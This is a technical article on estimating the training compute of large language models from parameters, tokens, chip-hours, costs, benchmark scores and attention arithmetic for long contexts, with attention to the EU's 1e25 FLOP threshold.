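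The figure for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is low mostly because of what its developers counted in the time. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it took 56 days on 1,024 chips to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. About nine of those days went on post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, and the team repeated several of these stages with different settings. Excluding those nine days, the implied utilization is about 28%.

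Without this check, an estimate from chip-hours can be far too high, as may be the case for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours and about 5 billion active parameters for the 120-billion-parameter version, but no token count. At 40% utilization, those hours amount to 3.0e24 FLOP. To use that much compute, a model with so few active parameters would have to process 100 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 36 trillion that Ciarfaglia and colleagues cite for Qwen3, a recent Chinese model. If gpt-oss processed 36 trillion tokens, utilization would be only 14%. OpenAI may have spent many of the hours on post-training, in which the model generates long texts and the chips do little arithmetic per hour. For EngGPT2, utilization in post-training was well below 10%.

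### From dollars to operations

Sometimes the only clue is what the training cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate costs from cloud rental prices by multiplying the price of a chip-hour by the number of chip-hours. Reversing the calculation gives the compute:

training compute = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

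The training runs for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged about 1.2e18 FLOP per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 would buy about 6e17 FLOP, and $30 million would buy about 1.8e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate the training computation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Comments from the company suggested that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Its best estimate is 3.4e25 FLOP, close to the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. The hypothetical inputs below, which assume H100s, give a similar range.

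| | Cost | Price per chip-hour | Utilization | Chip-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $20 million | $2.00 | 30% | 10 million | 1.1e25 FLOP |
| Middle | $35 million | $1.50 | 40% | 23 million | 3.3e25 FLOP |
| High | $50 million | $1.00 | 50% | 50 million | 8.9e25 FLOP |

The cost varies by a factor of 2.5 between the low and high cases, the price by 2 and the utilization by 1.7, so the vague wording about the cost is the largest source of error. Even the low case is slightly above the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but a somewhat higher price would put it below.

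The price is uncertain because large developers rarely pay public rental rates. Cottier and colleagues also calculated costs from the hardware's purchase price, spread over its useful life, plus electricity. Their estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. The researchers consider their hardware-based estimates for individual models accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or five for models that Google trained on its own chips.

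"Cost" can also mean several things. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Press reports and company statements seldom specify which cost is meant, or whether it includes experiments and salaries. Mistaking the purchase cost for the cost of the run would inflate the compute estimate by a factor of 20.

Some published training costs are just chip-hours multiplied by a price, so they add no information about computation. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is exactly $2 for each of its 2.788 million chip-hours. The cost of Olmo 3 is also $2 per chip-hour, and that of EngGPT2 is €2. Dividing these costs by the same price only returns the developers' own chip-hours, so it can't confirm them. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI had a stated cost but no chip-hours, so it used the cloud company Scaleway's rates to estimate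 1.1e25 FLOP. That is so close to the European threshold that a small change in the assumed price could move the model to the other side.

### GPT-4

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 applies the hardware formula to secondhand reports. The most widely repeated account, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describes about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at a utilization of 32% to 36%. The middle values give

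25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12e14 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

Using the lowest value for every input gives 1.9e25 FLOP, and using the highest gives 2.4e25 FLOP. This range is misleadingly narrow, because the inputs all come from one account and may be wrong together. Epoch AI's much wider margin for estimates of this kind allows for this. Estimates for other models nevertheless often start from the GPT-4 figure, so any error in it carries over to them.

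### Power draw and traffic between chips

Electricity use can help in estimating the number of chips when it is unknown. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one would account for nearly 1.4 kilowatts, and a 100-megawatt site could power about 73,000 of them. A training run at that site may use far fewer, since the developer may use many of the chips for other work.

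Direct measurements could in principle reveal much more. An inspector enforcing an international limit on training runs, for example, might have access to a data centre's sensors but not to the developer's code. One researcher tested this approach on a workstation with two V100s. The method took the energy the chips used above their idle level, subtracted a fixed overhead and the energy needed to move data to and from memory and between the chips, and divided the remainder by the energy per operation. The researcher derived these energy values from training runs with known operation counts.

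The tests covered 88 small language-model configurations, all of which kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. (A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still run far below its peak speed, so this percentage is not the utilization in the hardware formula.) The researcher repeatedly calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. Leaving out the measurements of memory activity and chip-to-chip traffic lowered it to 12.9%. A small neural network that received all the measurements reduced the error to 10.4%.

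Those errors are much smaller than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates, but the conditions were favourable. The runs used random tokens and only 16-bit numbers, on the same two chips that provided the calibration data. A frontier run uses thousands of chips, and a developer could switch to a number format that takes less energy per operation.

The researcher also designed training runs to deceive the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size could make a run of up to 1.7e25 FLOP appear below a limit of 1e25.

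## Comparing with models whose compute is known

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it, an analyst can start from a reference model whose training compute is known or well estimated and work out how much more or less computation the new model needed.

### Reference models

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes 33 models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Only nine have its "High-precision" label, and eight have no figure, just a judgement that they passed 1e25. Most of the figures below come from that list. The GPT-3 figure is OpenAI's own, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its research.

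| Model | Release | Training compute | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 FLOP | Parameters and tokens, published by OpenAI | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 FLOP | Secondhand reports of chips and running time | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 FLOP | Benchmark scores and some hardware details | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 FLOP | Parameters and tokens, published by Meta | High-precision |
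| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 FLOP | Training time, available hardware, company statements | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 FLOP | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 FLOP | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 FLOP | Scaled up from Grok 3 | No label, very uncertain |

The labels are not the same as the grades in Epoch AI's database documentation, which calls the GPT-4 estimate Speculative.

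As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still called Grok 4 the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up. It warns that the public statements behind the estimate are often vague. An error in the Grok 3 figures would also carry over to Grok 4, so an analyst can't treat the two models as independent references.

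The chip time and the compute figure are also only roughly consistent. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would amount to 8.8e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 implies 57% utilization, which is high for a large language model. At 40% utilization the total would be 3.5e26. xAI may have done some of the training with 8-bit numbers, which would explain the difference, but the published estimate doesn't establish whether it did.

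Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, repeats a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The post also gives 18 quintillion for GPT-1 and a fifty-million-fold increase from there, which implies 9e26 FLOP. If this is right, GPT-6 Astra took nearly twice as much compute as Grok 4. But it is unclear how the newspaper got the number or which stages of training it includes, so an analyst shouldn't use it as a reference.

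Writers on online forums give still larger figures for 2026 models, such as 1.3e27 FLOP. These are speculation. The calculation behind 1.3e27 assumes 200,000 H100s, three months of training, 40% utilization and the chips' 8-bit peak speed:

200,000 × 7.9e6 × 2e15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

The number of chips comes from a guess that a leading company devoted about 300 megawatts of its one or two gigawatts to the run. No developer has confirmed any of this for a particular model. With half as many chips and 16-bit numbers, the same calculation gives 3e26.

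### Multiplying by parameters and tokens

Training compute is proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so the sound way to scale from a reference model is to multiply by both ratios:

training compute = reference compute × (new N / reference N) × (new D / reference D)

The 6 in the 6ND rule cancels out when two models are compared. This helps if the reference figure comes from measured chip time, because that figure includes operations the rule leaves out. If the two models have similar designs, the new estimate will also include roughly the right share of those operations.

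DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from 2026, makes a good example. It has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, according to NVIDIA, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, gives its training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

3.8e25 × (49 / 405) × (32 / 15.6) ≈ 9.4e24 FLOP

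The new model was trained on twice the data but used an eighth of the parameters for each token, so it took about a quarter of the compute. This estimate is just below the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. But the token count is "more than" 32 trillion, and 34 trillion would bring the estimate up to the threshold, so the estimate doesn't show which side the model falls on.

Sometimes the developer reports the ratio between two models' compute. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP if GPT-4 took 2.1e25, as Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0e25 FLOP, because Inflection had reported that figure for the previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP, which is slightly more than Epoch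 AI's estimate but well within its margin of error.

A model's name or release date is a poor substitute for these ratios. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4, so the trend would predict

2.1e25 × 5^2.4 ≈ 1.0e27 FLOP

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article published by Transformer in late 2025, gets the same figure for GPT-5 by extrapolating from earlier GPT models, each of which took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, the predicted figure was at least 15 times too high. OpenAI didn't have enough spare chips for such a large run, and it had found that further training of an existing model improved performance more cheaply.

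The trend also describes only the largest models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that a median of three notable models per year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Without other evidence, an analyst should therefore expect a newly announced model to fall well below the trend line.

### Compute-optimal training

An analyst who knows only the ratio of two models' parameter counts could infer the ratio of their training tokens if developers always divided compute between parameters and tokens in the same way. There is a theory of how they should divide it.

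With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. Training is compute-optimal if the choice leads to the lowest possible loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a study of models that learn from images as well as text, uses a common method to find this point. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, plot the loss against the logarithm of N, fit a parabola and take its lowest point. They repeat this for other amounts of compute and fit a power law through the lowest points:

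best N ∝ C^a and best D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

C is the training compute. The exponents have to add up to 1 because C is proportional to N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 study made this approach well known, found that both exponents are close to one half. Parameters and tokens should then grow at the same rate, and if both grow k-fold, compute grows k²-fold. A compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters of another would be trained on ten times the tokens and take 100 times the compute. If the exponents differ, a k-fold increase in parameters multiplies compute by k^(1/a), where a is the exponent for parameters. With a = 0.45, a tenfold increase in parameters would mean 167 times the compute.

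Developers have used very different ratios of tokens to parameters. The last column below shows the result of starting from Llama 3.1 405B and squaring the ratio of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1e23 | 7.1e24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8e25 | (reference) |
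| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3e24 | 3.2e23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 650 | 9.4e24 | 5.6e23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3e24 | 3.9e22 |

Multiplying Llama 3.1 405B's compute by the square of the ratio of active parameters overestimates GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 23 and underestimates Trinity Large's by a factor of about 34. The error equals the ratio between the two models' tokens per active parameter. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 processed about ten times as many tokens per active parameter as Llama 3.1 405B, so the estimate is about a tenth of its actual compute.

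GPT-3 predates Hoffmann and colleagues' study, which led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The more recent models exceed that ratio largely because it minimises only the compute used in training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a smaller model needs less compute every time someone uses it.

Suppose a developer can reach the same quality with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, or with 50 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes 1.5e24 FLOP to train, compared with 1.2e24 for the larger one, but it saves 1e11 FLOP on every token it processes for users. After 3 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra training compute. A popular product can easily process more tokens than that.

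Mixture-of-experts designs further raise the ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Their inactive parameters add to what the model can learn without adding operations per token, so a developer has less reason to spend compute on more active parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a model that uses 3% of its parameters for each token.

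### Reading compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, an analyst knows how well the model performs but not N or D. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so the analyst can estimate compute from the scores.

Epoch AI starts with models whose compute and scores are both known. For each available benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near the top score, to relate score to compute. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. It takes the median of these estimates, so one unusual score has little effect.

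A made-up benchmark shows how the backward reading works. Let x be the base-ten logarithm of the training compute, and suppose that the fitted curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

Solving for x gives

x = 25 + ½ × ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% corresponds to 1e25 FLOP and a score of 80% to 4.9e25. In the steep middle of the curve, an error of two percentage points, such as 52% instead of 50%, raises the estimate by only 10%. Near the top, a score of 97% instead of 95% raises it by about 80%, from 3.0e26 to 5.5e26. Benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved are therefore of little use for estimating compute.

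An S-shaped curve seems reasonable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses closed frontier models with known compute to fit the upper limit of scores at each level of compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A sigmoid and a more flexible curve gave largely similar fits.

A bigger difficulty is that developers keep getting better results from the same compute. If the reference models are older and less efficient, the curve will overestimate how much compute a newer model needed. For example, if the compute needed to reach a given score falls by two-thirds each year, reference models that are a year older will make the estimate three times too high. Epoch AI therefore used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no benchmark-based figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model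 came out later than the others and had probably benefited from further progress.

The rate of algorithmic progress is also too uncertain for a precise correction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of capability and separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. In one version of its analysis, the estimated improvement in algorithmic quality at the frontier is 0.21 points a year on that scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41, about a twentyfold range. The main analysis measures the effect of compute within families of models that share algorithms and training data, but only three families had enough data, with around five models each.

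Epoch AI tested its method on models with known compute by refitting the curves without them and then estimating their compute from their scores. For the last three rows below, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from scores | Estimate / known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
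| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is good for a method that needs no information about the training run, and it is usually enough to identify the right order of magnitude. The method is less useful for judging whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Two of the seven estimates in the table are above 1e25 FLOP although the true figures are below it. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o also comes from benchmark scores, and if it were five times too high, the true figure would be 7.6e24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

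The method may also be less accurate in real use than in these tests. The models in the table all have openly available parameters, while the method is mainly meant to estimate compute for closed models from other companies. If those companies have better data or algorithms, their models will reach the same scores with less compute, and the estimates will be too high.

Two other practices can have the same effect. If test questions are in the training data, scores rise without a matching increase in compute. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make the small model score better than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch AI could mostly discount distillation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

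Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by using extra compute to generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer. On the made-up benchmark above, a model that improves from 50% to 80% by reasoning for longer would appear to have taken five times as much compute to train, even if its training hadn't changed. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so a curve fitted to older models is of little use for estimating their training compute. Epoch AI lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 1e25 FLOP, because their developers likely built them on models at least as capable as GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gives no figures.

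### Estimates by analogy

When benchmarks don't help either, analysts use looser comparisons. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it believes took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model, and Opus 4 is larger still. From this, Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, with a best guess of 1.5e26.

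Each step is plausible, but none involves a measurement of Opus 4, and the first depends partly on benchmark scores. Epoch AI adds that the model may be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This barely narrows the range, because its estimates for those two models differ by a factor of seven.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Movie Gen, a video model that Meta had reported training with slightly less than 1e25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in tests of which videos people preferred, and their developers had more computing resources. Epoch AI concluded that both models had probably taken more than 1e25 FLOP to train.

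This kind of argument can suggest which models used more compute, but not how much more. Even the order is uncertain, because better training data or a better method could also have produced the better videos. A large supply of chips shows only that a developer could have carried out a large run. Good output alone isn't enough evidence of a large run either. In mid-2025, Recraft V3 was near the top of the image model rankings, although its developer probably lacked the resources for a run of 1e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI put no image models on its list.

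### Circular reasoning

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can distort studies of how performance depends on compute. A model whose compute was estimated from the fitted curve lies on or near that curve by construction, so adding many such models to a graph makes the relationship look tighter than it is without adding any information about it. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to leave these estimates out of such analyses, and its database records how it obtained each figure so that researchers can identify them.

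The same thing can happen less visibly in an argument about policy. An analyst might infer from a model's high scores that its training compute passed the European Union's threshold, then cite that compute as evidence that the model is highly capable. Because the estimate was derived from the scores, it isn't separate evidence of what the model can do. It can still help determine whether the developer has legal duties, since those depend on the compute itself.

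### The size-ratio estimate

None of these methods works for a model that nobody has built. A forecaster may know only what the model is supposed to do, such as read a million pages at once or choose among millions of possible actions. It is then tempting to take a reference model and multiply its compute by how much larger the new model's inputs and outputs are:

training compute ≈ reference compute × (new input length / reference input length) × (new output size / reference output size)

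This is the size-ratio estimate. Suppose the reference model is Llama 3.1 405B, which can take about 131,000 tokens as input and chooses each output token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. A hypothetical model takes inputs 100 times as long and chooses from a list 100 times as large. The estimate is

3.8e25 × 100 × 100 = 3.8e29 FLOP

which is 760 times the figure for Grok 4.

The method is appealing because its inputs are easy to find. Developers often publish a model's context length (the number of tokens it can take into account at once) even when they keep N and D secret, and a forecaster can specify it for a hypothetical model. It also seems natural that a model with more to read and more to choose from would need more training. The formula also resembles the sound one, since both multiply a reference figure by two ratios.

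But the sound formula uses the ratios of active parameters and training tokens, and neither appears in the size-ratio estimate. That estimate would be right only if making the input 100 times as long, or the output 100 times as large, multiplied the training compute by 100. "Output size" is also ambiguous. It could mean the length of the output, the number of tokens in the vocabulary or the number of complete outputs the model could produce, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude.

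## How longer inputs change the cost

A Transformer uses the same parameters for each token however long the input is. A longer input increases the computation per token only through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. Attention is a small share of the arithmetic in most training runs, so a much longer input raises the total far less than the size-ratio estimate suggests.

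### What attention computes

To process "it" in the sentence "The museum sold the painting because it needed money," a model has to determine which earlier word the pronoun refers to. Each layer scores a token by multiplying each number in the query for "it" by the corresponding number in that token's key and adding up the products. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. If "museum" has most of the weight, the result consists mostly of the value for "museum". Queries, keys and values each have d numbers, where d is the model's width.

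Scoring one token takes d multiplications and d additions, or 2d FLOP, and mixing in its value takes another 2d. A token at position t in the sequence looks at t tokens, including itself, so it needs 4td FLOP in each layer. The layer's 12d² parameters take 24d² FLOP per token. The cost of attention relative to the cost of the parameters is therefore

4td / 24d² = t / 6d

The number of layers cancels out of the ratio. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass for both parts, so the forward-pass ratio also holds for training as a whole.

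A model that learns to predict the next token may look only at earlier tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer. The first token in a sequence has only itself to look at, while the last has all n. On average a token looks at about n/2, so for the whole sequence

attention cost / parameter cost ≈ n / 12d

The formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for the forward pass leads to the same ratio.

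### Why some published figures are twice as high

The model applies a mask that stops each token from using later positions. Some programs still calculate scores for all n positions and throw away the blocked ones, and some researchers count all n whatever the program does. In both cases, the ratio is n/(6d).

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) derives this version step by step. Its total also includes a repeated forward pass, which leaves the ratio unchanged because it repeats both kinds of arithmetic. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* also counts the masked positions. For a model with 18.4 billion parameters, a width of 6,144 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, its attention term adds 5.5%.

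*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that Hoffmann et al. and DeepSeek both estimate twice the computation for attention that Kaplan did, probably because they overlooked the causal mask. The higher estimate is correct for models without a causal mask, such as the encoder of a translation model, where every token attends to every other.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count of the operations for Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens. The total is 1.12 times the 6ND figure, between the two formulas' estimates of 1.08 and 1.17.

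Both formulas assume that a layer has 12d² parameters. For other designs, including mixture-of-experts models, dividing layers × n × d by the number of active parameters gives the lower version of the ratio, provided the attention heads together are as wide as the model.

### GPT-3 with a million-token input

With GPT-3's width of 12,288 and context of 2,048 tokens, attention adds only 1.4% to the cost of the parameters, or 2.8% with masked positions. With sequences of 1,000,000 tokens, the ratio becomes

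1,000,000 / (12 × 12,288) ≈ 6.8

or 13.6 with masked positions. The cost per token rises from 1.014 to 7.8 times the parameter cost, or from 1.028 to 14.6 times. The model therefore needs about 8 to 14 times as much arithmetic for each token as before.

The new input is 488 times as long. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 488 would overestimate the increase by a factor of 34 to 64. The overestimate would be even larger if a forecaster, reasoning that the computation for attention grows with the square of the length, multiplied by 488², or about 240,000.

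Only the attention arithmetic for a single sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. The table below compares two runs of 300 billion tokens each, the number GPT-3 processed, and excludes masked positions.

| | Sequences of 2,048 tokens | Sequences of 1,000,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 146 million | 300,000 | 1/488 |
| Parameter arithmetic per sequence | 2.1e15 FLOP | 1.0e18 FLOP | 488 |
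| Attention per sequence | 3.0e13 FLOP | 7.1e18 FLOP | 240,000 |
| Parameter arithmetic, whole run | 3.1e23 FLOP | 3.1e23 FLOP | 1 |
| Attention, whole run | 4.3e21 FLOP | 2.1e24 FLOP | 488 |
| Total, whole run | 3.2e23 FLOP | 2.4e24 FLOP | 7.7 |

Each sequence takes 240,000 times as much attention arithmetic, but the run contains 1/488 as many sequences, so attention arithmetic over the whole run grows 488-fold. Before the increase, attention made up little more than 1% of the run's total arithmetic.

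These figures assume full attention in every layer, but half of GPT-3's layers attend only to nearby tokens. If those layers kept the same short range for longer inputs, the increase would be roughly 4 to 8 times.

### Does a longer window need more training data?

The calculation above keeps the number of training tokens fixed. Multiplying by the length ratio instead keeps the number of sequences fixed. GPT-3 would then train on 146 million sequences of a million tokens each, or 146 trillion tokens, about four times the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. The computation would rise by a factor of about 3,700, even without counting masked positions.

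There is no general reason to expect longer inputs to require more training tokens. A language model learns from a prediction at every position, so one sequence of a million tokens provides about as many predictions as 488 sequences of 2,048. A forecaster who thinks a task needs more long examples should count their tokens in D, the number of training tokens, and explain why the task needs them.

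Few documents are a million tokens long, so developers often fill a sequence with several. Brown and colleagues packed short documents together and separated them with a special token. Meta added a mask to block attention between tokens in different documents. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how developers prepare training text, Meta found that the mask mattered little in ordinary training but was important for very long sequences. The mask also saves computation if the program skips the blocked comparisons. A million-token sequence of ten equally long documents then needs a tenth as much attention arithmetic as a single document of that length.

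### A worry from 2020

The forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, argued that large companies could already afford models 100 to 1,000 times larger. It listed sequence length as one possible obstacle. The post said that longer sequences would be "quadratically expensive" with the existing design, and that models were unlikely to reach inputs the length of a novel. It also said that researchers could probably find ways around the problem, though perhaps not within months.

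A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. At GPT-3's width, training entirely on sequences of that length would have taken about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much computation. The post estimated that GPT-3's training compute cost $5 million, so training on the longer sequences would have cost perhaps $9 million to $13 million if the chips ran equally efficiently. This is far less than the cost of the billion-dollar projects the post was considering.

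Memory was a better reason to worry about long inputs. With 130,000 tokens, the scores for one attention head in one layer fill a table of 17 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 34 gigabytes, more than a V100 could hold. Later programs avoid this by computing the table in blocks and never storing all of it.

Inputs as long as a novel are now common. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey of open models, lists a context of 8,000 tokens for Google's first Gemma models (early 2024), 128,000 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and 4 million for MiniMax-01 (January 2025). Both models in the DeepSeek-V4 series accept a million tokens.

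A model's published context length can be much longer than the sequences used to train it. MiniMax trained its model on sequences of up to 1 million tokens, a quarter of the published context length of 4 million. An analyst who used the published length to estimate the computation for attention would get a figure at least four times too high.

### Long sequences only at the end of training

Developers usually train on short sequences first and lengthen them near the end. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says it did this because attention takes more computation as sequences get longer. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the team raised the length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in six stages. It moved to the next stage once the model had recovered its performance on short inputs and could find a sentence hidden anywhere in a text of the new length.

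*The Announcement Carries the Cue* reports that the stages with longer inputs used about 800 billion of roughly 16.4 trillion training tokens, or 5%. At a length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds around 8% to this model's operation count if masked positions are counted and half that if they are not. At 131,072 tokens it adds 16 times as much, so the computation per token is about 1.6 to 2.2 times what it was at 8,192. If all 800 billion tokens had been in sequences of the maximum length, the total computation for the run would have risen by 3% to 6%, whereas multiplying by the length ratio would have predicted a sixteenfold increase.

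DeepSeek published the chip time for training on longer inputs separately. Its main training used sequences of 4,096 tokens. It then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 1,920 sequences of 32,768 tokens per step, and for another 1,000 steps on 480 sequences of 131,072 tokens per step. Each phase processed about 63 billion tokens, and together they make up less than 1% of the training data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the two phases took 119,000 of the 2.788 million total chip-hours, or 4.3%.

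| DeepSeek-V3 | Tokens | Chip-hours | Chip-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, 4,096 tokens per sequence | 14.8 trillion | 2,664,000 | 180 |
| Context extension, 32,768 and 131,072 tokens per sequence | 126 billion | 119,000 | 946 |

A token in the extension stages took about five times as much chip time, although the sequences were 8 and 32 times as long. Part of the increase may come from lower chip utilization rather than more operations.

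Qwen3's developers followed a similar plan. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, followed by "hundreds of billions" in sequences of 32,768. The long-sequence stage therefore accounts for less than 3% of the tokens.

If GPT-3's developers had used million-token sequences for only the last 5% of training, the total computation would have risen by between one third and two thirds. The table below compares this with the other calculations for a million-token GPT-3.

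| Method | Increase over GPT-3 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the length ratio | 240,000 times | 7.5e28 FLOP |
| Length ratio | 488 times | 1.5e26 FLOP |
| Attention formula, long sequences throughout | 8 to 14 times | 2.4e24 to 4.6e24 FLOP |
| Attention formula, long sequences for the last 5% | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 4.2e23 to 5.4e23 FLOP |

Squaring the ratio gives a result 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training run, the largest known. Both results from the attention formula are below the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

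A share of 5% may be too low for some hypothetical models. Finding one hidden sentence is an easy test, and a model that must combine evidence from thousands of pages might need much more training on long texts. Assuming long sequences throughout the run would be safer for an upper bound.

### Sparse and linear attention

Many recent models use sparse attention, which compares each token with only selected earlier tokens in at least some layers. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts the operations in several such designs. In GLM-5, a model from 2026, a small component called an indexer roughly scores every earlier token, and full attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

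In a model of GPT-3's shape, attention to only the 2,048 tokens the indexer ranks highest would add about 2.8% to the parameter cost, however long the input. The indexer's work would still grow with the length. If it needed a twentieth of the operations that full attention needs for each pair of tokens, it would add another 34% at a million tokens. The total cost per token would then be about 1.4 times the parameter cost, compared with 7.8 times for full attention. But if the indexer ranks a relevant token too low, the layer ignores it.

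Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a summary of fixed size, which the layer updates after each token. The computation per token doesn't depend on the length, but the summary can't keep every detail of a long text, so some developers combine both kinds of layer. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* covers one model with 8 full-attention layers and 24 linear ones, and another with 15 full-attention layers and 45 linear ones. If a quarter of its layers used full attention, a model of GPT-3's shape would need 2.7 times the computation per token that its parameters alone require at a million tokens, plus a fixed amount for the linear layers.

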